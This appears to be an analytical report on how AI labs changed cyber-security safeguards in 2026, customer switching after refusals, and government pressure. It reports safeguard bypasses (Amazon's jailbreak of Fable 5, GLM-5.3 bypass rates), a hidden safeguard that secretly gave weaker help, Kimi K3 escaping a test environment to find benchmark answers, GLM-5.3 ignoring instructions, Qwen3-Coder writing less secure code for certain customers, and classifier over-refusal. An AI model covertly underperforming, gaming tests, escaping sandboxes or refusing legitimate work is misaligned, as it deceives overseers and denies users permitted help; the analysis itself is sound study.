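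The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This assumption could fail if a rival released a model that was especially good at finding vulnerabilities, which would attract security teams regardless of how many requests Claude refused. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 pose the same problem because they were new models as well as less restrictive ones. Researchers would also have to sort the projects into groups before looking at the results, for example by whether a project's description mentions malware analysis or penetration testing.

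The best data would come from providers' logs. Anthropic can see which requests its classifiers blocked and whether the customer's use then fell, but not where the customer went. OpenRouter can see the same customer send work to several companies' models, so it could check whether customers turn to Kimi within minutes of a security refusal from Claude. It could compare that with what they do after an ordinary error or a rate limit. OpenRouter's users are unusual, but it could at least measure how refusals affect them.

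Outsiders could instead use public code to track each agent's share from week to week. Some coding agents add a line naming themselves to each commit, which is a saved set of changes to a project, and researchers could count these signatures in thousands of open-source projects. But users can turn the signatures off, and a signature may name the harness without naming the model. Much security work also produces no commit. Such a count would have missed Hugging Face's analysis of its attack log, and it would miss a vulnerability scan that found nothing to fix.

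Neither JetBrains's published survey results nor Ramp's letters on June, July, August and October contain such a comparison. Ramp began tracking AI spending by department with its October data, when engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify. If Ramp can separate security teams from the rest of engineering, it could run a rough version of the test on spending.

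## How American labs changed their rules, and what moved them

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their rules on security work mostly when they released more capable models, though in one case Anthropic did so under pressure from the US government. Both companies then loosened the rules for customers whose identity they had checked, and Anthropic later loosened them for everyone as its classifiers improved. User complaints led to a few quick reversals. There is less evidence that either company relaxed a rule to stop customers from leaving, and much of that evidence is only the timing of the changes.

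| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | New policy section on breaking into computers and networks | Tighter |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Classifiers and Trusted Access, with GPT-5.3-Codex | Tighter, with exemptions for approved users |
| April | Anthropic | Real-time classifiers and verified access, with Opus 4.7 | Tighter, with exemptions for approved users |
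| May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Looser for approved users |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Launch of Fable 5 | A stronger model for everyone, with tighter limits |
| 11 June | Anthropic | Visible fallbacks for requests about building AI models | More transparent, but no looser |
| 12 June | Anthropic, under a government order | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tighter |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Return of Fable 5 with a new classifier | Tighter than at launch |
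| 9 July | OpenAI | Extra checks on GPT-5.6 and new instructions for Codex's auto-review | Mostly tighter |
| 13 July | OpenAI | Return to the old auto-review instructions | Looser |
| August | Anthropic | Narrower biology classifier; Mythos 5 for more defenders | Looser |
| September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | Looser |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Three tiers of verified access | Looser for approved users |
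| November | Anthropic | New usage policy; Fable 5.2 | Looser |

### From written rules to automatic blocks

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure, which took effect a month later. Anthropic said it added the section because agents such as Claude Code had become powerful enough for criminals to misuse at scale. The company still supported looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent, so the change was aimed at attackers and, as written, placed no new limits on defenders.

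The same update relaxed Anthropic's ban on lobbying and campaign material, because users had said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic had therefore changed a rule in response to complaints well before the 2026 disputes over security work.

OpenAI tightened its automatic enforcement in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and added classifiers that watched for suspicious activity. By April, Codex was sending flagged requests to the weaker GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale. OpenAI gave the model's ability as its reason, explaining that its models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or even days.

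On the same day, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber and offered $10 million in API credits to defenders. It acknowledged that restrictions like these had long caused friction for people acting in good faith. For approved users, the scheme mainly restored some of the access that the new classifiers had just removed.

OpenAI also expected many providers to offer models with strong hacking skills soon, some of them open-weight, and said its own models therefore had to strengthen defence from the outset. Its reasoning seems to be that attackers would soon have such models whatever OpenAI did, so defenders needed a head start, though the statement could instead reflect a fear of losing security customers.

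Anthropic took a similar step with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. According to AppSec Santa, a website about software security, new classifiers scanned each request for prohibited or high-risk content before the model could reply. They blocked the author's request to Claude Code about a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) that was targeting Claude Code. Anthropic's later rules for Fable 5 classify malware analysis as benign, so by that standard the block was a false positive. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* notes that Anthropic launched the Cyber Verification Program alongside Opus 4.7.

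Anthropic was also preparing to release a stronger model. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and describes Fable's classifiers as an extension of earlier ones. Anthropic therefore probably used Opus 4.7 partly to prepare for Fable's release.

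Anthropic may also have been following OpenAI, which had opened its own programme ten weeks earlier. The timing is the only sign of this, and two companies with the same problem could easily have reached the same answer separately. In June, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described the leading labs as converging on selective access, which let them limit hacking while still making money from their most capable models.

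In May OpenAI loosened its rules for approved users again with GPT-5.5-Cyber. In return, it required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security from 1 June. It still blocked everyone from using its models to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack third parties' systems.

### Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

With Fable 5, Anthropic gave everyone access to a class of model that only a small group of partners could use before 9 June. But it also tightened its rules by sending more kinds of request to Opus 4.8, and admitted that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

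Anthropic said it had chosen cautious settings to release the model "both safely and quickly". With more time, it might have trained a more accurate classifier and blocked less legitimate work. Anthropic's stated goal was to bring advanced AI to as many users as possible, but a company racing its rivals would also have had reason to hurry. If competition sped up the launch, it may have made the rules for ordinary users stricter.

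Some security experts doubted that even these safeguards would stop serious attackers. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that they were "speed bumps rather than barricades", which would slow attackers but probably not stop those with the time and motivation to keep trying.

Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for a different safeguard, which covered requests about developing frontier language models. Fable's system card, the document describing its abilities and risks, had disclosed that the model would give less effective help with these requests without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reported a "huge outcry". Anthropic told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and said it would start sending such requests to Opus 4.8 and notifying the user, as it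 already did for security and biology.

Complaints clearly caused this change, since Anthropic reversed itself within two days and apologised to users. But it kept diverting the requests, and Willison would have preferred it to drop the category. The change may even have increased the number of blocks. Anthropic said a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weak points, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly and make very few mistakes.

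The notice also made it easier for customers to switch, because a developer who sees a fallback notice knows that another company's model might do better. When a model secretly holds back, the developer may instead blame a poor answer on the prompt or the difficulty of the task.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after their launch.

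The order followed the report by researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud business and is a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several vulnerabilities and write one demonstration. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access to Mythos had sent the administration into a panic.

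Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In a statement that day, it said the government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether Fable had given Amazon's researchers anything they could not get elsewhere. Less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

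Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outside experts had reached similar views. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts designed to support defensive work.

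Politics may have contributed to the order. Fortune (2026) reported that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Fortune also cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But the administration's worries extended beyond Anthropic. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

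Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the administration to reverse the order. Stamos said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Security experts feared that labs would remove abilities that defenders relied on. Moussouris warned that any fix for the Amazon finding would make the model less useful to defenders.

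Anthropic's fix supported her point. Working with the government, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted more harmless coding work. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

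On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. Within days some users complained that it had become more restrictive about coding.

Government pressure explains the new classifier better than Anthropic's own view of the risk does. Anthropic might have blocked the technique anyway, because it updates its classifiers as it learns of new bypasses. But it had concluded that this bypass revealed nothing dangerous, so without the order it would have had little reason to rush out a fix that interrupted ordinary coding more often.

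Anthropic then tried to make another such order less likely. It promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also called for regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers, which would make it harder for another American lab to win customers by being less strict.

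With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of target or attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

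A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 overall. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would also score 0. This suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale during the dispute, but comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge its danger.

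The same comparison affects what ordinary users may do, because Anthropic's limit on Fable's search for vulnerabilities depends on what other widely available models can find. If OpenAI or Moonshot releases a model that is better at finding flaws, Anthropic has a reason under its own policy to let Fable find more of them too, even if it has lost no customers to that rival.

### Codex complaints and the July rollback

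Complaints about OpenAI's security classifier had been building since the spring. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counts at least ten substantial reports of false positives on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July. The reports came from people maintaining their own code, administering servers or working on government projects. One report from July said GPT-5.6's classifiers had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. Another said the process for getting verified access had itself been blocked.

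Ten reports are very few for a product with millions of users, and many more people will have hit a block without filing one. The reports therefore show what kinds of work were blocked, but not how often.

OpenAI's rollback in July concerned a different system, called auto-review. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, the restricted area it works in, a separate agent approves or denies it instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents the system as a middle way between frequent human approval and full access for the agent.

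On 9 July OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for this reviewer. The reviewer then began to mistake normal uploads of code to private repositories for data theft. According to Vaughan, it also mistook publishing software packages for an attack, and routine scripts that replaced old credentials for attempts to steal them. On 13 July OpenAI restored the old instructions and, in its release notes, blamed a "prompting regression".

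The rollback did not change the security classifier. In late August, Vaughan was still describing false positives, including flags that carried over into unrelated sessions and stayed after the user logged out. OpenAI probably fixed auto-review faster because the new instructions interfered with something most developers do every day, and because it could go back to the previous version. Loosening the security classifier would have raised the risk of helping an attacker.

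OpenAI changed what happened to flagged requests. In April, Codex sent them to GPT-5.2 automatically. With GPT-5.6, it could run a further check while the user waited, and might offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI said this option would not switch models without telling the user. Users had more choice and could still get the stronger model's answer, but a burst of risky-looking activity could also lead to checks on everything they asked GPT-5.6's larger models.

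OpenAI describes these checks without explaining why it introduced them. The only evidence that it had learned from the outcry over Anthropic's hidden safeguard is that the checks arrived a month later. That evidence is weak because in April Codex was already showing a notice when it rerouted a request.

### Looser rules from August to November

Anthropic began in August with the narrower biology classifier, which it trained after consulting experts inside and outside the company. The change was mainly a technical improvement. Anthropic checked that it would still generally stop harmful and dual-use research.

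Later that month, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to more defenders. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Enterprise customers could use the model to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security and a wider Cyber Verification Program in the following weeks. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) described the aim as helping defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers could misuse such abilities.

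The announcement came after a summer of bad publicity. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model in July, and on 10 August more than 70 organisations signed the Bitcoin industry's letter asking for trusted access. ThaiCERT reported Anthropic's plans on 25 August, but Anthropic had already promised a broader trusted access programme when it launched Fable on 9 June. The pressure may have sped up the plan or made it more generous, though the timing is the only evidence of that.

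Fable 5.1 brought fewer security blocks in September, partly because Anthropic had changed the rules to let Fable look for vulnerabilities. In October the company replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers, and it soon relaxed some of the new terms. At first it aimed to answer applications within seven business days and was not yet reviewing products that approved companies wanted to sell to their own customers. Later it set a two-day target for the lowest tier and began to consider some defensive products.

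National security also influenced the October terms, and not only through the US government's role in reviewing the highest tier. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert a customer's access or force the customer to share it, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement clients. Customer demand alone is unlikely to have produced these conditions, although it may explain why Anthropic was willing to offer more access.

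In November Anthropic added the verification programme to its usage policy. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, the new policy also included warnings in the list of penalties, which previously began with slowing down a customer's access. Warnings may help customers who break a rule by mistake, but classifiers can still block legitimate requests.

With Fable 5.2, Anthropic again reduced security blocks and also cut the price by a fifth from that of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In September, OpenAI had been charging the old Fable prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic had now undercut it. Companies usually cut prices by 20% to win or keep customers. Anthropic may have reduced the blocks for the same reason, but it attributes the reduction to more accurate safeguards,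 which a company would want even without a rival.

OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards to how capable a model is. It classifies its newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, as "Critical" and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" under its Preparedness Framework, a system for classifying dangerous abilities. API models in either category get additional automated checks. These checks can cut off a customer's access for seven days, though support staff can restore it sooner. Stronger models may bring new restrictions even when OpenAI is trying to make its models easier for approved users to use.

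### Weighing the causes

More capable models best explain most of the tightening. OpenAI in February and Anthropic in June each introduced new safeguards with a stronger model and gave its hacking ability as the reason. Both also restricted their weaker models less. Anthropic allowed more security work on Opus than on Fable, and OpenAI left GPT-5.6 Luna out of the additional checks. If they had been responding mainly to general public alarm about AI, they would have had less reason to treat their models differently.

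Government action caused the suspension of Fable and most likely the stricter classifier that followed. It may also have had a lasting effect on Anthropic. After the government took a model off the market over a minor bypass, the company had to weigh annoying customers against the risk of losing the whole product again. A month of complaints about blocked requests would probably do far less harm to the company than another suspension.

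When the government scrutinized Anthropic, customers' complaints about its safeguards also helped the company show officials that it was being careful. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said its safeguards were "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". The same complaints counted against Fable with developers.

Complaints had the clearest effect on the hidden safeguard in June and probably caused the auto-review rollback in July. Neither company had to give up much protection. Anthropic kept diverting requests about building AI models, and OpenAI went back to a reviewer it had already considered safe enough. Complaints about the security classifiers took longer to show an effect, because reducing false positives can mean missing more attacks unless the classifier also improves. According to Vaughan, OpenAI says the volume of feedback influences which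 classifier problems it works on first, so complaints may matter even when they don't bring quick changes.

More accurate classifiers let Anthropic block fewer requests from August onwards, but they don't explain why it put so much work into improving them. On the day it launched Fable, Anthropic promised to reduce false positives. The published cases of customers switching to Chinese models came later, so they can't have been the original reason. Fear of losing customers could still have motivated Anthropic from the start, because the same announcement predicted that the blocks would frustrate some users. Anthropic also later said that its 30-day data retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers", so it was aware that safety rules could lose it business.

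In the announcements described here, no company cited lost customers as a reason for loosening a security rule. Companies rarely admit such things, so their silence is only weak evidence that lost customers didn't matter. In July, Anthropic matched OpenAI's more generous terms on usage limits within hours, while users had to wait until September for a substantial cut in Fable's security blocks. Part of the delay was technical, because a company can raise a usage limit at once but has to train and test a new classifier. The difference in speed also suggests, however, that Anthropic was much more willing to compete on price and usage than on how much security work it allowed.

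## How the pressure differs for labs in China and Europe

Anthropic could loosen Fable's safeguards in September and again in November because every request to Fable passes through systems that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A lab that publishes a model's weights can't control the copies people download. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Once the weights are public, the lab can't see who is using a copy, check their identity, tighten a classifier or withdraw the model. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

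The lab's main remaining control is over what the model learns. If the lab leaves material that teaches hacking out of the training data, the model will be worse at hacking wherever it runs. But this weakens the model for a hospital's security team as well as for a thief, and the lab can't restore the skill for the team by verifying its identity. Customers may also conclude that the model isn't very good, because it attempts the task and fails more often instead of refusing.

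The big Chinese labs lose control over copies of their models that people download, but they also sell access to the models on their own servers, where they can screen requests as Anthropic does.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot offers the best-documented example of a lab limiting what an open model learns. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and API in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding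 tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test. The test gives an agent the source code and compiled version of a program such as the Linux kernel, plus a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The program's defences are switched on, and the agent has three attempts to write an exploit that lets an attacker run any code they like. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

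| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 points out of 57.2). Maier calls the reduction more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. But the model's failure rate on the tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. A defender who needs to confirm one particular flaw would notice that, but it would probably do little to hinder an attacker who can choose among many flaws, because the model still succeeds four times out of five.

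Outsiders can't check these scores without the test, and Moonshot ran the model from its rival, DeepSeek, itself. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more useful than the one with DeepSeek, because Moonshot had little reason to exaggerate how well its released model could still hack.

### Whether caution cost Moonshot anything

Removing the data moved K3.1 Pro from about five points ahead of DeepSeek's model on this test to about five points behind it. A security team that wants an open model for exploit work therefore has a reason to choose DeepSeek. In that sense, Moonshot's caution did put it at a disadvantage to another Chinese lab.

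Moonshot probably lost little business by filtering K3.1 Pro. Most customers want ordinary coding, and for that work Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Test scores also don't show whether customers bought less. For example, the Bitcoin Red Team did most of its scanning with the older Kimi K3, which is far worse at writing exploits than even the filtered K3.1 Pro.

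Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). According to Maier, the company adds that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot's aim sets no fixed limit, because the company can release a stronger model each time an American lab does. Anthropic also ties Fable's limit on finding vulnerabilities to what rival models can do, so both companies could follow their policies while their models become steadily better at hacking.

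Moonshot may also have removed the data because of Beijing's draft export controls. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. But China published the draft only about a week before the model's launch, and Moonshot must have removed the data earlier, during training, though it could have known the controls were coming. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it puts less pressure on Moonshot than the bans suggest.

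Washington had begun pressuring Moonshot months earlier. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, also accused it of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot has American business to protect, since Cursor built its coding model on Kimi and Harvey built its legal model on it. If Moonshot had published the best downloadable hacking model, American officials would have had a new argument against the company.

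Moonshot's reputation was also in question. In August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. The timing fits pressure from Washington and concern about reputation better than it fits the Chinese draft, but timing is weak evidence, and Moonshot's stated reason may be true. Because the company kept most of the capability, governments' worries can't have been its only concern. It may have wanted to stay close to DeepSeek, or further cuts might have damaged the model's ordinary coding.

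### What Z.ai gained from GLM-5.2

Z.ai got some of its best publicity from American refusals. Its GLM-5.2 did the analysis at Hugging Face that American models had blocked. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentioned the episode as evidence that the company's models help defenders. Z.ai has been courting defenders as customers. It wrote on X that an open world "must also have an open shield", offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and launched a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that it says its models have found.

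An open-weight lab earns less from this kind of publicity than a closed lab would. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use or sell it without paying Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so Z.ai probably earned nothing from the model's most famous work. Other companies can also host the model for customers and keep the revenue.

Z.ai earns money from its own API and from coding subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The earlier sample job would cost about $0.79 at GLM-5.3's API prices, a quarter of its cost on Fable 5.1. Z.ai tested a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. It quickly became popular, although users hadn't officially been told who made it. They can't have chosen it because of the Hugging Face story, so it seems Z.ai would have been gaining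 users even if no American model had refused anything.

Z.ai could earn more revenue from security teams with GLM-5.3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not use the MIT licence for the model and that running it takes at least 217 GB, which the German site calls a brutal hardware hurdle. Many customers will have to pay a company to host the model, and some will choose Z.ai.

Customers of the hosted service still face some safety rules. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work (quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). A customer who moves from Claude to Z.ai's servers may therefore still have requests screened by a classifier.

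Z.ai's safeguards seem to allow more security work than Anthropic's. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed agents to help develop exploits, which Anthropic blocks on Fable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same methods failed against Claude. These researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so CAISI's finding is stronger evidence even though it concerns the older model.

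Z.ai took the opposite approach to Moonshot in training and deliberately had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities. The model became better at exploiting them than the company had planned. Z.ai then held back the weights from 14 to 28 August while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for such a delay. The delay probably did Z.ai little commercial harm, because it was already selling access to the model and anyone who wanted it in those two weeks had to use Z.ai's own service.

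### Government tests of Chinese models

Customers who switch to a Chinese model usually get one that is weaker at security work. In July, AISI published tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the likely leaders among open models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models had trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025.

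CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability at the level of Opus 4.6. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that blocked customers lost nothing by switching. Fable usually fell back to the newer Opus 4.8, and customers whose requests Opus 4.8 would have answered may have done better to accept that fallback.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5,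 though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 24.4% | The Decoder, from the government tests |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 32.2% | The Decoder, from the government tests |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Leading US models | 76.2% on average | The Decoder, from the government tests |

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer can't get the performance in the last row. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of advanced security requests with its standard safeguards on, though on a different test. For someone who needs an exploit and doesn't have verified access, a model that scores 32% is more useful than a more capable one that refuses.

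The capability gap has also been narrowing. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, reached a similar result, judging GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai also reported that the model scored slightly higher than both American rivals on CyberGym, which tests finding vulnerabilities. Defenders often need a model to find flaws more than to exploit them, so GLM-5.3 may already be good enough for them.

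In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's earlier estimate was four to seven months, but the two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap had grown.

GLM-5.3 has another drawback for customers who want an agent to work on live systems, where it needs to stay within the limits it was given. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. However, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

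American refusals may have kept Kimi K3 behind at hacking. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot did train it on Claude's outputs, those outputs would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block it. That would give American labs a commercial reason to refuse, since competitors can't train models on blocked answers. But any such protection was brief. Kimi's score on Moonshot's own test rose from 33% to 81% in about three months, and Moonshot attributes the model's skill to the company's own training data and tasks.

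### Qwen3-Coder and American customers

Some buyers worry more about the code a Chinese model writes than about how capable the model is. Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service for storing secrets, changing only the description of the customer. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports that apps for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the rates as 70% and 59%.

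Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor. With samples of that size, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The method was otherwise sound, because the researchers ran real attacks against working apps and kept the rest of the request identical. The company claims that the gap disappeared after it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. That claim needs independent testing, because Hirundo's business is modifying models.

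Other companies have reported similar patterns. Luria cites CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, in which mentioning Tibet raised the share of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. In tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, three out of four Chinese coding models produced code with more vulnerabilities when the prompt named the US government as the customer. These results don't prove that anyone planted the weaknesses, because a model could pick up such associations from its training data.

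The finding matters less for the security work that American models refuse. Qwen3-Coder is a small model, and Hirundo didn't test Kimi or GLM. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read an attack log, which produces no code that could carry a hidden weakness. A patch could carry one, even if the model runs on the customer's own servers. The customer could have a closed American model review the patch, if it doesn't refuse. But 59% of the apps Qwen3-Coder wrote for the Chinese contractor were hackable too, so anyone using it should check its code, whoever the code is for.

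### Bans and the debate in Washington

An American company that wants to use a Chinese model may also face government restrictions or scrutiny. 三村 discusses a US government order excluding DeepSeek. For companies covered by such a rule, the model's price and refusal rate no longer matter. Luria reports that House committees are also investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models. Cursor was one of the easiest places for a blocked Claude customer to try Kimi or GLM, so pressure on it could make switching harder for thousands of small customers.

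Wider restrictions are possible, as Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 gives malicious actors much greater capabilities, but acknowledged that defenders benefit too.

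OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in this argument, because restrictions on open models would remove the competitor that blocked customers turn to most often. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and AISI, which sells no models, also describes the release of highly cyber-capable weights as a persistent and irreversible risk.

The US government could ban American companies from hosting or buying Chinese models, and most would obey, but it couldn't delete the copies already on private machines, and criminals would keep using them. Defenders would then depend even more on how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI approve applications for verified access.

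### European law and European buyers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters active at a time, multiplied by the number of training tokens. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens. A model can therefore be among the best open ones at hacking without clearly exceeding the threshold, although the European Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

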